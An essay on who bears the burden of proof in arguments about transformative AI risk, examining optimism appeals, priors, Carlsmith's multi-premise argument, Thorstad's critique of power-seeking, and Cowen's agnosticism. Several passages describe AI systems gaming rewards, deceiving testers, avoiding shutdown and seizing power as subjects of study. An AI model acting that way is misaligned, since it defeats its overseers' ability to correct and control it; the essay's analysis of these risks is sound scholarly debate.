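# Optimism and the Burden of Proof in Arguments about Transformative AI

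## The three appeals and what a burden of proof is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers, company heads and commentators disagree about how its arrival would go. Some expect large benefits and an adjustment that societies can manage. Others see a real chance of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an irrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the evidence that would settle the disagreement doesn't exist yet, so people often argue first about which side has to make its case and which side may hold its position until then.

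In the autumn of 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. In the exchange that followed, both men gave reasons for their views, but each also, in effect, placed the burden of proof on the other. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) declines the debate and argues that doomsday scenarios rest on a poor idea of intelligence. Any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. On this view, anyone who forecasts an all-conquering machine owes an explanation. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) replies that each generation of the GPT language models has been more capable than the last. Progress will level off somewhere, but there is "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any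 particular point", including just below human ability, so anyone who counts on a ceiling should produce the argument for it. Pinker's November response, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), cites Alexander's odds of human extinction by AI, which run from one in five to one in three. Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026).

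### Three appeals to optimism

An optimism appeal is an argument for a good outcome that rests on a general reason for confidence rather than on details of the system in question. One example is the argument that AI will turn out well because people have always coped. A laboratory that calls its model safe because of what testers found is not making an optimism appeal, since it relies on evidence about that model. Three kinds of optimism appeal are common, and each needs a premise that its users usually leave unstated.

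The appeal to adaptability starts from what people have already lived through:

- Premise: People and their institutions have adjusted to earlier upheavals.
- Unstated premise: AI will leave them as much time and as many means to adjust as those upheavals did.
- Conclusion: People and their institutions will adjust to AI.

The appeal to precedent starts from the record of technologies, or of the warnings about them:

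- Premise: Earlier technologies did more good than harm, and the people who predicted ruin were wrong.
- Unstated premise: AI resembles those technologies, or the warnings about it resemble those warnings, in whatever made things turn out well.
- Conclusion: AI will turn out well, or the warnings about it will fail.

The appeal to the unthinkable alternative starts from what would follow if the optimist were wrong or nobody took the optimist's advice:

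- Premise: The alternative to the optimistic view, or to the course that goes with it, is intolerable or not really available.
- Unstated premise: We may leave such an alternative out of account, even when the question is what will happen.
- Conclusion: We should accept the optimistic view, or take the course.

A critic can accept all the history behind the first two appeals and still deny that transformative AI is similar enough to those past cases for the conclusion to follow. The third appeal's unstated premise is reasonable for choosing what to do, because a planner can drop an action that nobody is able to take. It is a bad premise for judging how likely an outcome is, because an outcome doesn't become less probable when people can't bear to think about it.

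Unstated premises matter on every side of this debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's case against fears of AI. Andreessen states that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, but he leaves implicit the premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. Most readers will accept the stated premise, so the dispute is about the implicit one.

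### Burdens in debate, in law and in policy

A burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim or lose the point by default. Its counterpart, a presumption, is what people take as true, or leave in place, until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Both are clearest where there are written rules and a judge.

According to the website Debate Central, the opening speech in a school debate must prove the motion, and more broadly whoever asserts something must prove it. The other team has a burden too. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, quote a debating society's guidelines under which an argument stands, however weak, until the opposing team rebuts it. The adjudicator may not penalise a factual error that the opponents failed to point out. A team can therefore win with a false claim, and this is accepted because the contest is about skill. Pinker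 and Alexander agree that live debates are a poor way to find the truth.

Criminal courts place a much heavier burden on the prosecution, which must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence need only expose a weakness in the case. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, lists two lower standards that courts use elsewhere, "clear and convincing evidence" and "preponderance of the evidence". He explains that criminal trials are imbalanced because convicting an innocent person is a graver injustice than letting a guilty one go. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994) discusses the scholar Richard Gaskins's observation that courts deliberately exclude self-serving statements, third-hand accounts and lay guesses about technical matters. Rules about the burden of proof also compensate for the resulting lack of information.

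An argument from ignorance infers that a claim is false because no one has found evidence for it, or true because no one has found evidence against it. Logic textbooks warn against this reasoning. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports that the legal scholar Ronald Allen defends it as legitimate in litigation, because courts have to reach a verdict despite uncertainty.

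In policy, the burden of proof determines what happens while a question is still in dispute. Regulators can keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, or leave it on sale until someone shows harm. Commercial aviation takes the stricter approach. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) cites its design target of less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Navaie wants a "sharply asymmetric and precautionary" burden for claims that an AI system is safe, with stricter evidence required as the possible failure becomes worse and less reversible. He doesn't apply the aviation figure to AI, because AI lacks the failure statistics that would make such a figure meaningful.

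### Whately and the advantage of holding the ground

Modern accounts of presumption in argument usually begin with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century Anglican archbishop. In *Elements of Rhetoric*, Whately wrote that a position with the presumption in its favor stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He insisted that this doesn't make the position probable. A prisoner on trial is presumed innocent, but the court doesn't take his innocence for granted, or it would have to release him at once. It also doesn't suppose that most prisoners are innocent.

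One of Whately's examples is a presumption in favour of every existing institution. He was willing to suppose that most institutions could be improved, but argued that, "since a change is not a good in itself", anyone who wants a change must give a reason for it, and must show both that the present arrangement is inconvenient and that a better one is possible. He compared an arguer who forgets the presumption in their favour to troops who could have held their fortress but marched out to fight in the open and lost.

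Whately also saw that presumptions can conflict. A person who wants to lift a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. In the case of AI, Whately's rules can put the burden of proof on either side. Companies are already building ever more capable systems, so a law that stopped them would be both a change and a restriction, with two presumptions against it. But if those systems are going to alter nearly every existing institution, their builders are the people proposing a change, and they must justify it.

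Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, regard this as a general gap. Whately relied on common sense to identify presumptions and to decide which of two competing presumptions should prevail. Godden and Walton also revive an objection by the logician Alfred Sidgwick, who pointed out in 1884 that nobody has the authority to set the rules of ordinary argument. If someone ignores a burden of proof, the only penalty is that the assertion stays untested and the audience unconvinced. Most of the argument about AI takes place in essays, interviews and posts, where no judge can rule against a side for failing to meet its burden. Telling an opponent "the burden is on you" is therefore a request, and the opponent can make the same request in return.

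Having the presumption can also make a person lazy. Whately's example was a man who was raised among Christians, had never asked why he should believe, and looked for reasons only when someone attacked his faith. Much the same could happen to someone who has always assumed that technology turns out well.

### Burdens that shift, and burdens that should be equal

Walton treats argument as a dialogue between two sides, and defines the burden of proof as the weight of argument that one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Part of that burden stays fixed for the whole exchange and depends on what each side has undertaken to prove, the rules, how plausible each thesis was to begin with, and special concerns such as safety. The rest shifts from turn to turn. Anyone who makes an assertion must back it if challenged, even if they made it within a question. Walton imagines a member of parliament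 who asks why the government has singled out local people for "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The minister replies that the government is doing its best to retrain them. This reply lets the description pass, and it would have been stronger to ask for evidence that the cutbacks were savage. The question "Why would you give up the cures that AI will bring?" similarly presupposes that the cures are coming and that caution would forfeit them.

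The same approach shows when an argument from ignorance is a good one. A customer who has lost her receipt claims that a dry cleaner mislaid her dress, and the cleaner's books show no record of it. The judge may find for the cleaner, because it was up to the customer to prove that she handed the dress in. She can't argue that she did so just because the cleaner has failed to prove she didn't. In Walton's other example, a thorough investigation finds no evidence that a man is a spy. That counts in his favour, and arguably it is no longer ignorance. So the strength of the argument that nobody has found a danger depends on how hard people looked and whether their search could have found one.

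Dare and Kingsbury think that arguers claim an unequal burden of proof far too often. They consider it legitimate when it serves the aim of the activity, but think it seldom helps in finding the truth. It can suit debate, which displays skill, and criminal law, which protects rights. They cite a New Zealand court that dismissed a cannabis charge because the police search had been unreasonable, although the police had found the drug in the man's pocket. An unequal burden can also suit questions of safety. A householder who lends a ladder to the man clearing the gutters should have to vouch for its safety, because "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls". Such a rule accepts many errors of one kind to avoid a few of another.

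When the aim is truth, as in science and philosophy, all sides have the same duty to give reasons. Dare and Kingsbury give the example of peptic ulcers, which doctors in the early 1980s blamed on excess stomach acid. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report research that linked ulcers to a bacterium. Their 1988 double-blind trial clearly showed its role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default therapy until 1994. The profession had treated the acid theory as the default and asked too much of its rival. An established theory can seem to have a lighter burden because its supporters have already done their share of the work and can point to it. Dare and Kingsbury grant that doctors had some reason to be cautious about prescribing antibiotics, since the old treatment was effective and safe and the new drugs had side effects.

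They admit exceptions in which an unequal burden helps to bring out the truth. The buyer of a used car must check it, because the seller has a motive to hide its faults. Taxpayers must prove their income, because they keep the records. Like the car seller, an AI company has a motive to hide faults, which is a reason for outsiders to do the checking. It also has access to the facts, as the taxpayer does, which is a reason to make the company produce the proof.

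Distinguishing two kinds of burden reduces the disagreement about how common unequal burdens are. *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2013) separates an "attitudinal" burden to have enough evidence for what one believes from a "dialectical" burden to give that evidence in discussion. Different rules govern the two, so an optimist may not have to answer every blogger who worries about AI but still needs good grounds for optimism.

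### What to believe, and what to do while unsure

The ulcer case shows that asking "who has to prove it?" can confuse two questions: what to believe about how AI will turn out, and what to do while nobody is sure.

Walton gives the example of a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as though it were, and then check. This presumption is sensible because a mistake could do serious harm. It isn't an estimate of the chance that the gun is loaded, which may be quite small. Walton adds that doing nothing is also a choice, since a gun left lying around can be dangerous too. Godden (2022), in *On the Normativity of Presumptions*, says that with presumptions of this sort in general, the evidence alone doesn't sufficiently support the claim, and a practical reason makes up the difference.

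In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but he has joined the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This argument for acting doesn't require a settled view of how large the risk is. People who disagree about the risk can also agree on much of the policy. Robbins says that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

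Each side can treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. A critic may show that caution is wise without showing that disaster is likely. If an optimist shows that nobody has proved disaster will happen, it doesn't follow that it won't happen or that going ahead is wise. How probable a harm must be to justify a given precaution is a separate problem, and the answer depends on what would be lost by acting and by waiting.

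### Priors and Bayes' rule

For questions of belief, a prior probability is more exact than a burden of proof. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence at hand. It often comes from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, the set of past cases one compares with the new case.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used priors to interpret the reaction that a forecast is "too wild". He gives the example of a founder who announces that their startup will be the next Google. There may be millions of startups, and almost none end up like Google, so the claim starts out very improbable. The founder can then explain what sets this startup apart. On this reading, "too wild" means a low starting probability that evidence can overcome. Choosing the reference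 class is often the hard part, since the same claim can belong to several classes with very different base rates.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that evidence should make. It is simplest with odds. A claim with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99: one chance that it is true for every 99 that it is false. For a claim H and evidence E, the rule is:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

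The left side is the odds after the evidence. On the right, the first term is the prior odds and the last is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the evidence is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. If the evidence turns up for half of the true claims and one in twenty of the false ones, it turns up for 50 true claims and 495 false ones. So 50 of the 545 claims with the evidence are true, or about 9%.

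People who argue over a result like this can easily talk past each other. The sceptic is right that the claim is still probably false, and the worried party is right that it is now nine times as probable as it was. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring it to about even odds. Evidence of limited strength can shift any prior except complete certainty, meaning a prior of exactly zero or exactly one. If the prior is zero, the odds are also zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio still gives zero.

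Put this way, a burden of proof can be measured. Karnofsky gives a 15 to 30% chance that this is, in one sense or another, the most important century in history. On one of his ways of counting, the prior for any given century is about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 15% requires evidence about 180 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and raising it to 30% requires a ratio of about 430. That is a demanding standard, but someone can try to meet it. If they are only told to "prove it", they can't tell how much evidence is enough.

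### When an appeal is a prior

An optimism appeal is a legitimate prior if it rests on cases similar to the new one in relevant ways, yields a rough probability, and can change in response to evidence. If it does none of these things, it only shifts more of the burden of proof to the other side, and we learn nothing about AI from it. An appeal that meets one or two of the conditions deserves some weight, but probably less than the person making it would like.

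The objection to the would-be Google passes easily. There are many startups to compare it with, their success rate is low but not zero, and a few years of extraordinary growth would raise the estimate. "People always adapt" usually fails. People who say it tend not to name cases or give a rate, and they can describe almost any loss afterwards as adaptation. The appeal could pass if its defender listed the upheavals, including those that some societies did not survive, counted how often people recovered and how long it took, and said in advance which facts about AI would lower the estimate. The appeal to the unthinkable alternative is the least likely to pass as a ground for belief, because it doesn't start from cases at all. It may still give a reason for choosing one course over another.

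People who worry about AI have to meet the same conditions. "Nobody can rule it out" fails in the same way as "people always adapt", because it has no cases or probability behind it and almost no evidence would count against it. Alexander's argument from the GPT models does better, at least on whether AI will keep improving. It rests on a series of cases, and a new generation that was no better than the last would count against it. The claim that more capable systems would kill anyone is separate and needs its own evidence.

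## The view that those who predict catastrophe must prove it

Several well-known writers on AI think that the people who predict an existential catastrophe have never made their case. These writers treat catastrophe as the unusual claim, so they put the burden of proof on those who predict it. Until someone meets that burden, they think everyone else may expect AI to go roughly as other powerful technologies have gone.

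### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that no one is good at predicting the long-term effects of a radical new technology, or even the medium-term ones. The printing press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suggests that it played a part in Europe's wars of religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press, but nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea of what it would do. Nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era knew what was coming either, and he doubts that anyone foresaw the final effects of fire. He applies his conclusion equally to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI.

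If Cowen is right, anyone who forecasts that AI will kill everyone is claiming foresight that people have never had. He recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. On this view, existential catastrophe is a "distant possibility", like any other specific future.

Cowen's argument is harder to answer than the usual appeal to precedent because it assumes only that people can forecast the effects of AI no better than they could have forecast those of the printing press. The effects themselves need not be similar. A critic who lists the ways in which AI is new may even help Cowen, because novelty makes forecasting harder.

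Cowen also refuses to debate the pessimists on their own terms. He argues that destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything ends is short and easy to tell, while explaining how a changed society would work is much harder. He therefore expects people who reason about the future from a blank slate to become more pessimistic the longer they talk, whatever the facts are. He is especially wary of a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" from LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place.

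Cowen still supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He also argues that the old stability is ending anyway and that a confident civilisation would welcome more intelligence. These are reasons to go ahead with AI, but they don't bear on how likely a catastrophe is.

### AI as a normal technology

Cowen says little about what will happen if there is no catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say much more in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. In his July 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

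Their argument depends on distinguishing four things that people often confuse. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. Each has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Benefits and harms mostly arise when people deploy AI, so the world can change slowly even when invention is very fast.

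Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners gained little from electrifying their plants until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in AI. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already begun to treat. Self-driving cars improved through the same kind of feedback loop as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, but AlphaZero needed a few hours and the cars needed over two decades,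 because mistakes on the road can have serious consequences. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor added in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. These numbers are from 2024 and 2025 and will have changed since, but they support the claim that access to a capability doesn't tell us how much people use it.

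Slow diffusion by itself wouldn't make AI safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about controlling misalignment, which occurs when a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. The standard thought experiment is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that no organisation would give such a system that much power, because systems have to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts them with important ones. A system told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. But a system could behave well in tests and badly later, and researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining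 a model's internals, monitoring it in use and limiting what it can access.

They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurement would show whether it was on course to hit. They contrast this with a forecast of nuclear war, which more observation probably wouldn't settle.

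Astronomers didn't need proof that the asteroid YR4 would hit before they were justified in tracking it. A 2% chance was reason enough to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that research doesn't have to wait for proof, and they want more funding for it, but they object to restrictions. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think the published probabilities of AI catastrophe are such beliefs. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the structure of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no useful reference class and no precise model, so their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

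That criticism applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. It also leaves a gap in their own position, since they describe their picture as the median outcome but decline to attach probabilities to it. A person could accept their median and still think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst tenth of outcomes would be.

Since 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan have stated the limits of their thesis more clearly. They wrote in the newsletter that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of making better AI systems. In a 2026 talk, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some such break occurs. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they also grant that an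 attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. They rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover, to deal with misuse, and hold that precautionary restrictions need a stronger justification than other measures.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were treating AI self-improvement as something to measure. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced a research organisation that will repeatedly test whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results aren't.

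Some critics think the burden of proof has already moved. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) grants that people who expected great things of AI once had to prove them, but argues that anyone who says AI can't do some human task should now have to explain why. That is a fair challenge to someone who doubts AI's capabilities. It is a weaker objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely and base their case on what people do with them.

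### Andreessen's demand for a test

Marc Andreessen is blunter in placing the burden of proof on people who fear AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen Horowitz, 2023), he asks them what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was getting close. He complains that their only answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

The questions are good, and anyone who could offer only that answer would deserve the complaint. But parts of the pessimists' case can be tested. For instance, developers can check whether a model deceives its testers, and whether training against deception reduces it. Nobody can safely test the final step, in which a system powerful enough to kill everyone does so, but the lack of such a test isn't evidence of safety. Andreessen faces the same difficulty when he argues, in the podcast *AI Will Save The World with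 Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), that AI won't destroy the world and may save it. Someone could ask him what would falsify that.

### Arguments with many steps

Cowen's remark about nine-part arguments points to a mathematical objection. A conclusion that depends on several premises all being true can be doubtful even when each premise is likely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a well-known argument of this type in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The table lists them in simplified form and shows what happens if each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are. The 80% figure is for illustration and isn't Carlsmith's estimate.

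| Premise | Chance that it and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 64% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 51% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 41% |
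| The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 33% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 26% |

Multiplying six probabilities of 0.8, one for each premise, gives the conclusion a probability of about 0.26. The conclusion is only about a third as likely as any one premise, but a reader who accepts each premise in turn may think it is about as likely as they are. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a person would have to be more than 99% sure, on average, of each premise.

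The objection is powerful against someone who is nearly certain of doom, but much weaker against someone who is only worried, because even a 26% chance of losing the future is an enormous risk.

There is also a way of misusing the multiplication. The correct rule is:

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_6) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_6 \mid A_1, \dots, A_5)$$

Each factor in Carlsmith's calculation is the probability of a premise given that all the earlier premises are true. This avoids the mistake of treating linked premises as independent. Suppose that two premises each have a 50% chance of being true, but both depend on the same fact, so they are either both true or both false. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, but the real chance that both are true is 50%. Premises about AI are often linked in this way. For example, if companies do build very powerful agents, that is evidence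 about their incentives.

The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, power-seeking AI. Carlsmith's argument leaves out terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen, for instance, so a low probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI doesn't imply a low probability of AI catastrophe in general. If a second, independent route had the same 26% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.74², or about 45%.

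Optimistic arguments can also depend on many premises. In Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, diffusion stays slow, early testing catches dangerous systems, control methods keep up and no sudden break occurs. If each of these four premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Nobody should therefore multiply out the probabilities in the pessimistic story while taking the detailed optimistic one for granted. Catastrophe may still be unlikely, because things could go well in many other ways.

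### Thorstad on power-seeking

Multiplying the probabilities of premises shows how doubts accumulate, but a critic still has to give reasons for doubting particular ones. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives reasons to doubt Carlsmith's premises about alignment and power-seeking. Both premises draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would tend to want the same means, such as power.

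Thorstad says that this idea covers several claims of different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a still stronger one, that many agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, very few people who want money or influence try to take over the world.

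He asks for a "correspondingly strong argument" for the strongest claim, that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. This claim needs more support than the milder claim that they will pursue power, because any agent that does the former also does the latter. The catastrophic claim therefore can't be more probable than the milder one and is likely to be less probable. Evidence for the milder claim can fall far short of establishing the catastrophic one.

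One common argument for the strong claim starts from examples of training going wrong. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that mistakes like these will happen and that some will go unnoticed, but he denies that they show how a system could come to care so little about people that it would disempower all of them. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, and nobody would worry about it. He adds that the striking examples come from simple agents, while language models understand a good deal about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer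 research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The GPT-4o test is the weakest part of Thorstad's case, because a model's answers about what it would do are limited evidence of how it would act as an agent with a task to finish. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them. His point about degree is much stronger. The end of human control is a long way from buckets and keys, and anyone who infers one from the other has to supply the steps in between.

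Some researchers have tried to support predictions of catastrophe with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of models, states which leave an agent more options give it more power under most ways of assigning rewards. Being shut down leaves an agent with one option, staying shut down, so under most reward assignments the best policy avoids it. "Most" here means most of the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards among the states. Suppose that an agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms, and that it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. It will shut down, but if those values are rearranged in every possible way, one of the rooms is the better choice in most of the arrangements.

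Thorstad objects that counting the ways an agent's values could be rearranged is weak evidence about the agents people will actually build. He uses himself as an example, since he would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. One could swap the values he gives to those two outcomes, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the available crimes increases the number of bad rearrangements without making him more dangerous. An AI system's values will depend on how it learns and what its developers train it on, and the model used for the counting includes neither.

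Thorstad also imagines "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If developers replaced the single shutdown state with Dreamland, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements would favour entering it. Either the danger has an easy fix or, as Thorstad finds more plausible, a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. In the second case, the number of states was never a good way to predict what the agent would do.

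Thorstad's objections could lower the estimate a good deal. If a reader put the alignment and power-seeking premises at 30% each and left the other four at 80%, the product would fall from 26% to about 4%. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems will seek catastrophic power, but he doesn't claim to show that they won't. A reader who was relying on those arguments should become less worried, by an amount that depends on what the reader thought before hearing them.

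### The safe uncertainty fallacy

People easily slide from "nobody has shown that this will happen" to "this won't happen". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accuses Cowen, whose blog is Marginal Revolution (MR), of doing so. The fallacy is to infer that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander put the chance of existential catastrophe at 33%, so he too thought AI would probably turn out all right, but he objects to using uncertainty as the reason for thinking so.

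He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, and that nobody knows what it will do. Very few people would conclude that it was nothing to worry about.

Alexander then looks for a better argument behind Cowen's words. He considers base rates, but replies that each side can pick past cases that suit it. He also considers the argument that extinction is only one of many possible futures. The aliens might want to share their technology, study humans, buy uranium, convert everyone to their religion or settle on Venus, or they might have died long ago and left the ship drifting. If "they kill everyone" is one of a hundred such possibilities, the danger seems to be only 1%. By the same reasoning, thinking of another hundred harmless possibilities would halve it to 0.5%.

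The calculation assumes that every item on the list is equally likely and equally specific, but the person who writes the list decides how finely to divide it. A pessimist could instead split the fatal outcome into death by plague, heat, bombardment and so on. With 99 harmless items and 99 ways to die, the same method gives 50%, even though nothing about the aliens has changed.

Catastrophe can be likely even if every specific scenario leading to it is unlikely. A doctor may be unable to say what a 95-year-old patient will die of, and death from any particular cause in any particular month may be improbable. The patient is still very likely to die within ten years, because the probabilities of all these possible deaths add up. "AI causes an existential catastrophe" and "AI goes well" each cover many specific scenarios. To compare them, we need the total probability of each group, which we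 can't infer from the improbability of single scenarios.

Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorem is very similar to Alexander's objection to Cowen. Turner and colleagues count the ways to rearrange rewards and find that most of them favor avoiding shutdown. Cowen, as Alexander reads him, counts possible futures and finds that humanity survives in most of them. Neither count shows much until someone explains why the items counted should have equal weight.

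Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a related problem. He says we should give a statement we know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", a probability of 50%. But if we then hear that bloxors come in three sorts, greeblic and two others with equally meaningless names, one third looks as reasonable as one half, although we have learned only how someone has divided bloxors up. Since ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, neither Alexander's high probability of catastrophe nor Cowen's "distant possibility" can be derived from it, and Alexander's 33% has to rest on other reasons.

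Alexander also considers whether Cowen is relying on a rule that the chance of something is zero until someone proves it. His counterexample is from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people worried that the new virus could spread from person to person. By his account, doctors searched the literature, found that nobody had studied the question, and announced that there was no evidence of human-to-human spread. When asked for evidence that the virus couldn't spread this way, they said they didn't need any because this was the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until data contradict it. They then opposed quarantines, and the virus turned out to spread between people very easily.

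The doctors made a bad kind of argument from ignorance, since nobody had yet looked for the evidence. But Alexander doesn't think every unproved claim deserves serious concern. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he assumes it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. That assumption rests on the base rate, and the missing proof adds nothing to it.

Cowen expects great disruption and thinks that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, but he accepts that catastrophe is a "distant possibility". That phrase is vague enough to cover very different views. Alexander asks whether it means 33%, the 5 to 10% that he reports as the median AI researcher's answer in a survey, or 1%. Somebody who means 10% might agree with Alexander about most of what to do, while somebody who means 1% disagrees with him sharply. If Cowen won't give even a rough range, nobody can tell how much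 evidence would change his mind.

### What is left of Cowen's case

Cowen's suspicion of elaborate arguments is partly justified. Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable. "An AI escapes, copies itself to a data centre and designs a virus" is at most as likely as "an AI escapes", even though the longer version is more vivid and may be more convincing. Someone who has spent years filling in such a story should expect to overrate it. But people also elaborate an argument to support its premises, and that can properly raise the probability of the conclusion. Thorstad, too, adds conceptual categories when he separates his versions of instrumental convergence, and they make the debate clearer. A reader should ask whether each new part brings in evidence that could have come out the other way. If an experiment could have shown that models don't deceive their testers, but it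 showed that they do, some of the argument's added persuasiveness is justified.

Cowen is probably also right that people find destruction easier to describe than adjustment. A forecaster who can list twenty ways for AI to kill everyone and only two ways for societies to cope may have spent more time on the first list. But people also fail to foresee harms, so it is less clear how far to correct for this. Presumably nobody in Gutenberg's day predicted *Mein Kampf*, just as nobody predicted the scientific revolution.

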